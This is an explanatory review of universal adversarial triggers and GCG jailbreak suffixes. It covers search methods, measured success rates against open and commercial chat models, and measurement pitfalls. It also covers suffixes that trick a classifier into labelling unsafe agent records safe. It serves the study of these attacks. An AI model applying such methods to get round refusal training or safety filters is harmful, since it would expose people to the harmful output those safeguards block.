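# Universal adversarial triggers and whether jailbreak suffixes are truly universal

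## What "universal" means for an adversarial trigger

An adversarial trigger is a short string of text that changes a language model's behaviour when added to the input. An automated search produces it, and the result usually looks like gibberish. Researchers first built triggers to disrupt text classifiers and simple text generators. Since 2023, most of the work has focused on getting chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

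After a chat model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some developers use example answers for the model to copy (fine-tuned models), and others use people's or other models' preferences between answers (preference-optimised models). A jailbreak is an input that gets round this training. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for instance by asking the model to play a character who has no rules. A jailbreak suffix is an automatically generated trigger that the attacker appends to a harmful request.

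*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method behind most suffix research, and reported suffixes that worked on many requests and on models not used in the search. Later studies disputed how far this holds. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about the word "universal", which covers several different claims.

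### From images to text

The word comes from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would make a classifier mislabel almost any photograph. Write $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, and $\mu$ for the distribution of natural images. A pattern $v$ is universal if

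$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

$\xi$ caps the size of the pattern so that a person hardly notices it, and $\delta$ is the largest share of images whose label may stay the same. With $\delta = 0.1$, one fixed pattern has to change the label of at least 90 percent of images. So even at the start, "universal" meant working on a chosen share of images rather than on all of them. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) calls the share of images whose label changes the fooling ratio.

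Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 images and then tested it on 50,000 held-out images, which the search had not used. Held-out images are the real test because a pattern could otherwise score well only because of quirks in the images used to compute it. The fooling rates on the held-out images were 93.3 percent for the network CaffeNet and 84.0 percent for ResNet-152, about the same as on the images used in the search.

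They also tested each pattern on five other networks and called the patterns "doubly universal" because they worked there too, "to some extent". Each pattern fooled its own network on at least 77 percent of held-out images. No pattern fooled another network on more than 74 percent, and the lowest rate was 39 percent. With a threshold of 75 percent, all six patterns would count as universal across images but none would across networks.

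Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, carried the idea over to text. Text comes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and nobody can nudge a token by an invisible amount, so the cap $\xi$ drops out and the length of the trigger takes its place. The attacker also wants a particular output now, where any wrong label would do for images. The search therefore looks for the trigger $t_{adv}$ that minimises the average loss for a target output $\tilde{y}$ over inputs $t$ from a dataset $\mathcal{T}$:

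$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\big].$$

For a chat model $m$ and a suffix $s$, the counterpart of the 2016 condition would be

$$\mathbb{P}_{q\sim D}\big(J(m(q+s),q)=1\big)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $q$ is a harmful request from some distribution $D$, and the judge $J$ returns 1 if the response counts as harmful. On a finite list of requests, the share of successes is the attack success rate (ASR). Two people can agree on every experiment and still disagree about universality, because they have different requests, models, judges or thresholds in mind.

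### Requests, models and kinds of harm

Universality across requests means that one trigger works on many requests put to the same model, including held-out ones. Transfer means that a trigger found on one model, the source, works on another, the target. Papers differ in how they use these terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls attacks "universal" if they work on a range of queries and "transferable" if they work beyond the model they came from. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls both transfer, within a model and between models.

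Transfer matters because GCG needs gradients, which an attacker can compute only with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. (Vassilev and colleagues' definition of white-box access also includes knowledge of the training data.) Gradients indicate how the output would shift if a given token changed. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. To use GCG against a closed commercial model, an attacker therefore has to find the suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. If it does, the attack takes almost no skill because, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out, anyone can copy and paste a string that somebody else has found.

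The remaining claim concerns harm domains, which are kinds of misuse such as chemical weapons, cyberattack or hate speech. People who build safeguards use "universal" in their own way here. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in one domain. "Domain-wide jailbreak" is a less confusing name. The definition reflects the attacker that safeguard builders fear most, a novice who wants to make a weapon. Such a person needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is of little use. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the research group FAR.AI sets the threshold at 75 percent of a domain's questions.

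A domain-wide jailbreak need not be a trigger. It could also be a role-play script or a cipher. A high score on a mixed list of requests does not show that a jailbreak works throughout a given domain. If 5 requests in 100 concern biological weapons, a suffix can reach 95 percent and fail on all five. This is a realistic worry because developers protect some domains much more strongly than others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the same model's robustness varies a lot from domain to domain.

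### That a trigger exists, and that a search finds one

Each of these claims also has a weaker version, that some trigger with the property exists, and a stronger one, that a search reliably finds such a trigger. One working trigger is enough to prove the weaker version. Testing the stronger version requires repeating the search and measuring how often it succeeds.

Zou and colleagues, for example, optimised one suffix on 25 requests for each of two open models, tested it on 100 held-out requests, and concluded that universal attacks "clearly exist in these models". Their design supports that conclusion but doesn't show how many further runs would have done as well. Ball and colleagues designed their experiment so that it could also test the stronger claim. For each of 100 requests, they ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model.

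The difference affects whether defenders can rely on blocking a list of known strings. Such a list might work for a while if good triggers exist but searches seldom find them, but it is hopeless if every new run finds a different one. Earlier work on images suggested that new runs do find different ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reshuffled their images, ran the algorithm again, and got patterns that fooled the same network but had little numerical similarity to one another.

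### One table, several verdicts

Suppose a laboratory runs its search three times on one model, obtains suffixes A, B and C, and tries each on the same ten requests. It then tries C on a second model.

| Suffix | Model | Requests on which it succeeds | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1, 2 | 20% |
| B | first | 2, 3, 4 | 30% |
| C | first | 3 to 10 | 80% |
| Average of A, B and C | first | | 43% |
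| Best single suffix | first | | 80% |
| Any of the three | first | 1 to 10 | 100% |
| C | second | one request | 10% |

The laboratory could accurately report an attack success rate of 43, 80 or 100 percent. The average, 43 percent, estimates how well a suffix from one more run of the search would perform. The most effective suffix found so far scores 80 percent. An attacker who tries all three suffixes in turn reaches 100 percent, though no single suffix in the table does. Zou and colleagues reported figures of all these types, so a figure quoted from their paper means little unless its type is given.

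Suffix C is universal at a threshold of 80 percent, but no suffix is at 90 percent. The search found a suffix that met the 80 percent threshold in only one of three runs. C got one answer out of the second model, which shows that transfer can happen, but also that C is close to useless there. If requests 1 and 2 are the only ones about chemical weapons, C fails on that whole domain, while A, the weakest of the three suffixes, covers it completely. A defender who blocks the string C reduces the combined success rate from 100 to 40 percent but leaves the chemical weapons requests as exposed as before.

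All of this assumes that the ten requests are held out. If the search used requests 3 to 10 to build C, its 80 percent success rate is not evidence that it generalizes. Picking the best of three suffixes on the same requests used for the published score also inflates that score. With only ten requests, the estimate is also imprecise, since eight successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

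### How researchers count a success

Repeating a request can raise the success rate, as trying several suffixes can. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) works through a case from the literature in which one attack had 392 attempts per request and GCG had one. With 392 attempts, a request that works one time in a hundred has a 98 percent chance of being counted as a success.

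They also gave Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak comparison, 50 times each, with increased sampling randomness and no jailbreak. Counting a request as a success if any of its 50 attempts worked, they got a success rate of 83 percent; the earlier study had reported 31 percent for single attempts. Many of the requests were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on adult dating apps), so neither figure is a good measure of the model's safety. The gap between them shows how much the counting rule can affect the reported success rate.

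A suffix's measured success also depends on the judge, the method used to decide whether a response counts as a jailbreak. The simplest judge is a string match, which searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without them as a success, including nonsense. A classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard 2, a language model trained for this purpose, labels responses safe or unsafe. Other researchers give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging. Ball and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which agreed with human raters 98.65 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, with human judgement where needed. Sharma and colleagues used a stricter test, a rubric that awards points for each technical detail a useful answer would contain. A suffix that produces a willing but vague reply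 passes most of these tests but fails the rubric.

Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not cancel out. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

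In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. The measured rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge's errors lower the rate on one model and raise it on the other. Such errors distort low scores most. A judge with a false-positive rate of 10 percent would, on average, credit a suffix that never works with one success in ten, the same rate C achieved on the second model. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes are especially likely to produce false positives, since they can confuse a model into rambling replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

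### The refusal direction

Researchers can measure more than a model's behaviour. Software wraps each user message in a template before a chat model receives it, adding a few fixed tokens after the message to close the user's turn and open the model's. These chat template tokens sit between the suffix and the first word of the answer. The user cannot change them, and the model processes them last before it replies, so they are a natural place to look for the computation that determines whether it refuses.

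Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there. At every layer of its computation a model holds a long vector of numbers, an activation, for each token. Call it $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ for input $t$, token position $i$ and layer $l$. They averaged these vectors over 128 harmful instructions, averaged them again over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

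$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t).$$

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and template position. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation instructions while changing little else. That vector $\mathbf{r}$ is the refusal direction, written $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ when scaled to length one.

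To test the direction, they erased it from every activation, replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$. Refusals of harmful instructions fell sharply across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, including both fine-tuned and preference-optimised models. When they added the vector to the activations, the models refused harmless instructions. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

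If a model refuses very different requests through a single direction in its activations, then one string that pushes activations away from that direction could make the model comply with all of them, and universality across requests would be less surprising. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed this direction, though they tested only one suffix on one small model.

Later, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of requests, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Many of these directions differed substantially, yet adding any of them raised refusals in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other research that found families of directions that control refusal,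 and a separate direction for whether the model represents a request as harmful.

The recipe also varies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same subtraction to refused and non-refused prompts, whereas Arditi and colleagues applied it to harmful and harmless ones. The two contrasts nearly coincide for ordinary requests, but they differ for a harmful request with a working suffix attached, because the model no longer refuses it even though it is still harmful.

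## The first universal triggers for language models, 2019

In 2019, most attacks on language software worked on one input at a time. An attacker altered a particular film review until a classifier misclassified it, then started again on the next. Wallace and colleagues wanted a string that would work on any input. Their motive was partly security, since an attacker who already has such a string doesn't need access to the model at the time of the attack. They also wanted a tool for studying models, because a string that works on thousands of reviews has to exploit a general pattern in how the model maps inputs to outputs, rather than something peculiar to one review.

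### How the search works

The search starts from a trigger of fixed length made of filler, such as "the the the", and puts it in front of every input in a batch. The model represents each token as a vector, its embedding. The search computes the loss for the target output, averages it over the batch, and takes the gradient with respect to the embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$ of the trigger's $i$-th token. This gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if another token, with embedding $\mathbf{e}'$, took that place:

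$$[\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}_i]^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}.$$

The search calculates this number for every token in the vocabulary and shortlists the tokens with the lowest values, which takes less computing than running the model once. The estimate is only approximate because it assumes the loss changes linearly from one token to another, so the search then runs the model with the shortlisted tokens in place and measures the actual loss. It moves through the trigger from left to right, keeps the few best versions at each position (beam search), and repeats the process on new batches.

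Averaging over the batch makes the trigger universal, because a swap that helps on one review but hurts on the rest scores poorly. GCG descends from this search.

Wallace and colleagues also restarted the search from different points and reached similar losses each time. They concluded that many effective triggers exist. This is some evidence that the search finds triggers reliably, although it is based on loss rather than measured attack success.

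### Reviews, inferences and questions

The first target was a small network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from the trigger, since adding "amazing" to a bad review would be too easy a way to fool the network. Three unrelated words cut the network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, and another three cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. Longer triggers worked better. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46 percent with a one-word trigger and to 13 percent with a ten-word trigger.

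The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The trigger was a single word placed before the hypothesis. The search used the gradients of two models trained on SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, but not those of a third model, which represented words differently (using ELMo). Without a trigger, all three models classified about 90 percent of entailment pairs correctly. Any of the five best trigger words reduced that to below 2 percent for every model, so transfer to the third model was almost perfect on these pairs. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less, by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points.

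For question answering, the models had to mark the answer to a question within a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer in advance, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and used the search to find the words around it. An attack succeeded only if the model marked exactly the false answer. They built the triggers on a model called BiDAF and then tried them on three others. The table gives success rates in percent, first with only the false answer in front of the paragraph, then with the full trigger.

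| Question | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF reading characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 → 31.6 | 3.2 → 14.2 | 12.9 → 49.7 | 0.0 → 20.6 |
| Who | 13.8 → 48.3 | 14.5 → 21.9 | 1.0 → 4.2 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| When | 28.6 → 44.0 | 19.2 → 20.8 | 26.5 → 31.4 | 7.7 → 18.0 |
| Where | 16.9 → 46.7 | 5.4 → 9.4 | 0.6 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 9.4 |

The triggers transferred to other models, but very unevenly. The "why" trigger succeeded more often on the ELMo model than on the model used to find it, while the "who" trigger almost never worked on the ELMo model. Some of the apparent transfer had little to do with the search. On QANet, the "when" trigger succeeded 20.8 percent of the time, but the date alone succeeded 19.2 percent of the time. Searching on two copies of BiDAF at once raised the success rate in seven of the nine transfer cases for "who", "when" and "where".

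In the best-known result from this experiment, 72 percent of "why" questions drew a violent answer from the ELMo model. Wallace and colleagues got this figure after deleting words from the trigger and checking on that same model which deletions helped. An attacker without access to the target model could not have done that.

### GPT-2

The last experiment is the closest to today's jailbreaks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, generates text instead of assigning labels, so Wallace and colleagues searched for a six-token trigger that made a set of racist statements more likely as continuations. They labelled the outputs by hand and judged 63 of 100 from the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) to be explicitly racist. With the same trigger, a version three times as large produced 58 in 100. The trigger ended in the name of a racial group, but that name alone produced only 2 in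 100.

These counts are weaker evidence of universality than they look. In those trials, the model received only the trigger, with no user text after it, so the counts do not measure how often the trigger works across different inputs. The only evidence for that is example outputs. The published shares for the smaller model's four categories also add up to 110 percent, so at least one of them is wrong. The two GPT-2 models are closely related, which makes this an easy case of transfer.

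### Dataset bias

Why should one word defeat three inference models? Wallace and colleagues looked for the answer in the training data. For each word in SNLI's hypotheses they computed its pointwise mutual information with each label,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(c\mid w)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is how common label $c$ is overall and $P(c\mid w)$ is how common it is where the word $w$ occurs. The score is high when the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. All ten of the trigger words they listed for contradiction ranked in the top 3 percent. Many were words of absence or sleep, which people had evidently reached for when they had to write a sentence that contradicted a scene. The reverse test worked too. Wallace and colleagues took words with the highest scores for contradiction, with no gradient search at all, and put them in front of entailment hypotheses.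 One model's accuracy fell to between 1 and 4 percent.

A trigger of this kind should transfer between models trained on the same data. If a word appears almost only in contradictions, a model of any architecture can reduce its training error by treating the word as a sign of contradiction. A search on one model then finds a correlation in the data that the other models will also have learned. The trigger should lose its effect on a model whose training data lacks the correlation. The 2019 experiments could not test this second prediction because all the models for a given task had the same training set.

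Wallace and colleagues suspect that bias also explains why their triggers could rarely turn other answers into "entailment". Inference models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A fixed string cannot exploit this tendency because it cannot repeat the words of every premise.

The results for question answering were more mixed. When each question was cut down to its question word, BiDAF gave the false answer 96 to 100 percent of the time, so it was largely matching "when" to anything that looked like a date. But triggers made from the words that most often surround real answers did only slightly better than the false answer alone. Deleting any word from an optimised trigger weakened it on BiDAF but sometimes strengthened it on the ELMo model. The triggers evidently exploited both a shortcut common to the models and quirks of the source model, which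 would explain the uneven transfer in the table.

### The geometric hypothesis

Label bias cannot explain the GPT-2 trigger, since GPT-2 did not learn from labels. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a trigger acts like a compressed version of its target text. The gibberish would land in the same region of the model's embedding space as the racist statements used to find it, so the model would continue as if it had read something racist, largely regardless of the input that comes with the trigger.

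To test this, they compared the 2019 trigger and three variants of it with the target statements, other racist sentences not used in the search, and several groups of harmless sentences. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer vectors over the tokens of each sentence, then used UMAP to reduce the averages to fewer dimensions. The triggers clustered with both sets of racist text and away from the harmless groups. On average, this held under four distance measures and with up to 250 dimensions kept.

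But the evidence is thin. It covers three triggers on one small model, and UMAP can distort distances. The other two triggers, which targeted flat-Earth and anti-vaccination text, also lay close to sentences opposing those views, and they did not consistently produce the intended output. Closeness may therefore reflect a text's topic more than its stance. The racist trigger is also an awkward test case because it ends in a meaningful word. When Subhash and colleagues replaced that word with 100 random English words, only five gave problematic output. They also did not move a trigger's representation to see whether the output changed, so the clustering might accompany the effect without causing it.

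### From one task to many

Each of the 2019 classifiers did one task, but a general language model does whatever task the user sets, so one trigger might work across many tasks. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, looked for such a trigger on small open models used as classifiers. When they reran the 2019 search over five tasks at once, the resulting trigger changed the source model's accuracy by at most three percentage points if the prompt contained no worked examples. Their own method did better, finding a four-token string on one model that cut paraphrase-detection accuracy by 45 and 41 points on two others, though it cut accuracy on a test of physical reasoning by only 1 to 3 points. On one of those two models, strings of three different lengths caused identical drops on four of the five tasks, which would happen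 if each string made the model give the same answer every time.

Commercial models now do this kind of work. In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, which its founder described as giving up text generation in exchange for fast, structured decisions (Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Given a question and a text, Jev returns a probability for each possible answer. Microsoft was selling a competitor by mid-October, according to Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*.

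Jev's weights are secret, so nobody outside the company can compute gradients. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) instead used a trial-and-error search that makes random word-level edits to a suffix, measures the average probability of the wrong answer over ten documents, and keeps the versions that raise it most. They ran the search on nine datasets, each with its own yes-or-no question, such as whether a news text is about sports. The suffix could not contain words that name the subject, so the correct answer stayed the same.

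One suffix per dataset changed Jev's classification of 114 of 264 held-out documents (43 percent) that it had previously classified correctly and with confidence. A neutral note changed none. The suffixes' success rate ranged from 10 percent on two datasets to 67 percent on patents. Searches for a suffix tailored to a single document succeeded on 32 percent of documents, but this comparison favors the universal suffixes because their searches used far more queries. The nine universal searches cost about $27 in total.

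Liu and colleagues then tried each suffix on the other eight datasets, which makes 72 ordered pairs. They call this transfer, although the model stays the same and only the documents and the question change. On average, a suffix flipped 18 percent of documents. Most suffixes were of limited use outside their own task, and the rate was below 20 percent in 51 of the pairs. But one suffix, found on full-length scientific papers, was close to universal over much of the collection, flipping 90 to 100 percent of documents on five other datasets. Without that suffix, the average would be at most about 13 percent.

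The optimised suffixes depended on particular words in a particular order, and shuffling the words reduced the flips to zero. They did not work as commands. Plain instructions to give the wrong answer flipped nothing in 10,240 paired tests on emails. Many of the suffixes resembled a second question about whether the negative answer was right, and Liu and colleagues think Jev used this as evidence when answering the real question. They also added a warning to Jev's instructions, telling it to ignore any instructions inside the text. This cut the flips from 42 to 7 on four datasets but made nearly every document flip on the other five, apparently because the warning contained words that completed the pattern.

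### When the classifier is the safeguard

A wrong news topic is only a nuisance, but developers also use such models to screen user requests and check what AI agents do, where a wrong label can let something harmful through. Liu and colleagues tested this on records of agents' actions, placing the suffix in text that an outsider could have written, such as an email the agent had read. A single suffix caused 9 of 30 unsafe records to be labeled "safe" on one benchmark and 1 of 30 on the other. It lowered the danger score of all 30 records on both.

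The search needs the model's probabilities, which a company can hide when it uses Jev as a filter. But an attacker can buy access to the same model, search on a question of their own, and then use the resulting string against the filter. The 72 pairs suggest that a string chosen blindly would usually fail, and that an attacker who tried many strings on many questions might find a much better one. None of the pairs involved a safety decision, so it is still unknown how well a string found on news or patents would work against a safety filter.

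Other tests of Jev had mixed results. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found it harder to fool than several general-purpose models when it screened harmful requests, but weaker at catching phishing emails. However, most of their attacks were fixed texts, a kind that Jev also resisted in *FlipJev*. Attacks built separately for each input flipped 46.3 percent of its correct decisions in *JevAdvBench* (2026). Such figures depend on whether the edits leave the right answer unchanged. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that checking for this substantially lowered the measured success of attacks on models of this type.

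One easy countermeasure would be to ask the same question in two formats. On five of the nine datasets, suffixes that flipped Jev's yes-or-no answer never changed its answer when the question offered named options instead, so a filter that acted on a warning in either format would have stopped them. But when Liu and colleagues searched for a suffix against the named-options format, using a set of short questions, the suffix they found flipped about 80 percent of the answers in both formats.

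## The 2023 suffix attack on chat models

The 2019 triggers worked on classifiers and on GPT-2, which had no refusal training. Chat models are trained not to produce the output an attacker wants, so the attacker has to overcome that training. Earlier automated searches had done this poorly, even with full access to a model's weights. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that a small change to the existing search methods was enough to overcome it.

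### An affirmative opening as the target

Zou and colleagues gave each request a target opening that agrees and repeats the task, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". Their search minimises a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with that opening. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already knew that a model that begins by agreeing tends to carry on. Zou and colleagues decided against targeting a full harmful answer, such as a given set of bomb-making instructions, because a request has many possible answers and a suffix tied to one of them would be useless for other requests.

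Write $q$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of the target opening. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(q,s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\big(y_i\mid q+s,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big),$$

which is low when the model is likely to produce the whole opening. The search can compute this number without generating an answer or asking a judge about it.

The formula does not include the rest of the answer. In a talk titled *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), a co-author of the paper, called it "amazing" that the harmful instructions usually follow once the suffix has made the opening likely. Kolter said this approach works much better than inserting a fake agreement into the conversation as if the model had written it.

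The target opening repeats the request because a search aimed only at the word "Sure" could succeed with a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke. Even with the longer target, a model can agree and then write something useless, so a low loss does not guarantee a successful jailbreak.

### How GCG searches

Like the 2019 search, GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests some of them by running the model. It shortlists tokens for every position in the suffix, randomly samples single-token swaps from these shortlists, measures the actual loss for each, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. Then it computes new gradients and repeats the process.

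The closest earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance and compared token swaps only there. GCG compares swaps at all positions, using about the same amount of computation.

To find a universal suffix, the search adds up the losses over $n$ requests and a set $M$ of source models:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{m\in M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_m(q_j,s).$$

Each request has its own target opening, but all requests share one suffix. The search begins with one request and adds another only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which worked better than using all 25 requests from the start. It also rescales the requests' gradients to the same length before adding them, so no single request dominates.

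Adding gradients across models is simple only if the models split text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues used Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models that split text the same way because both are built on Meta's Llama. The target model can split text differently, because the finished suffix is plain text.

### The AdvBench requests

Zou and colleagues also built a test set, AdvBench, with 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly. They wrote 50 of the requests and 100 of the strings by hand. An "uncensored" version of Vicuna then generated new ones, imitating five handwritten examples at a time.

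This procedure produced many repetitive requests. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counted 24 requests containing the word "bomb" among the 520 in the released version, several of them asking for the same tutorial in slightly different words. A random sample of 25 requests has about a 70 percent chance of including at least one of these 24. Held-out requests can therefore be near-copies of requests used in the search, which makes them an easier test of universality than they appear. Some later researchers removed the duplicates. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a selection of 50.

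Many of the requests are also fairly harmless in practice. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a later test set, reports that one author searched Google for answers to 20 random AdvBench requests and found them for half.

### Results on one model

Zou and colleagues first searched for triggers and tested them on the same model. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for two seven-billion-parameter models. The search produced a separate trigger for each string or request in the first two rows, and one suffix per model in the last two.

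| Test | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 88 | 25 | 57 | 3 |
| Single request | 99 | 95 | 56 | 45 |
| 25 requests used in the search | 100 | 96 | 88 | 36 |
| 100 held-out requests | 98 | 98 | 84 | 35 |

The bottom row is the paper's main evidence for universality across requests. One suffix made Vicuna comply with 98 of the 100 held-out requests, and another made Llama 2 comply with 84. Neither suffix did much worse on these than on the requests used to find it.

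The Llama 2 result is more important than the Vicuna result. Vicuna was so weakly protected that AutoPrompt also reached 98 percent. When Nguyen and colleagues gave both models their 50 requests with no attack, one of their stricter judges counted 24 percent of Vicuna's answers as harmful and none of Llama 2's. On Llama 2, GCG did far better than AutoPrompt, so the choice of search method mattered there.

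On Llama 2, suffixes made for a single request succeeded on only 56 of 100 requests, while the one universal suffix succeeded on 84, even though a suffix should be easier to find for one request than for many. Part of the explanation may be luck, because the 56 percent summarises 100 separate searches, including those that got stuck, while the 84 percent comes from one search that may have gone unusually well. Adding requests one by one may also help the search escape dead ends. Repeating the universal search many times would help to separate the two explanations.

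Such scores depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran their own, shorter GCG searches and scored the answers in three ways. On Llama 2, the success rate was 34 percent when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase, 4 percent with a trained classifier, and 18 percent with a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answer was. On Vicuna, the three rates were 90, 36 and 34 percent. By the last measure, GCG raised Vicuna's rate by only ten points compared with no attack.

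*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on two smaller models. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 93 to 63 percent on one and from 69 to 40 percent on the other when the answers were judged by GPT-4o rather than by a search for refusal phrases. These results don't directly correct the 2023 figures, because the searches and the judging differed. But Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, so their 84 percent shows that the suffix reliably stopped Llama 2 from refusing, but is weaker evidence that the answers were useful.

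### Transfer to commercial models

The team had not planned to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they were discussing their success with Meta's open model when one of them, Zifan Wang, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. The team was surprised that it worked.

For the systematic test, Zou and colleagues made three suffixes using the same 25 requests. Two came from separate runs on a pair of Vicuna models, and the third from a run on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models. They also joined all three into one long suffix, then tried the four suffixes on 388 new requests. The success rates below are percentages from the paper's results table.

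| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble (any of the four strings) | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

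The paper's running text gives ensemble success rates of 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 percent for GPT-4 in one place, but "up to 84%" for the two models in another.

The fourth row shows how well one fixed string transferred. The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix worked on nearly half the requests put to GPT-3.5 and more than a quarter of those put to GPT-4, well above the success rates for the requests alone. On Claude 2, it worked on 7 of 388 requests, so it transferred slightly but would be of almost no use to an attacker.

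The ensemble row gives results for an attacker who tries all four strings, not for any single universal suffix. The slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, soon blurred this distinction by showing the ensemble figures under the label "With Attack". Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that anyone could now use any of the leading chatbots to generate almost unlimited harmful information, but Claude 2 had complied with only 8 of 388 requests, even when the attacker could try all four strings. Kolter demonstrated the attack live on GPT-3.5 that December and told the audience that it worked "about half the time", which fits the single-suffix figure.

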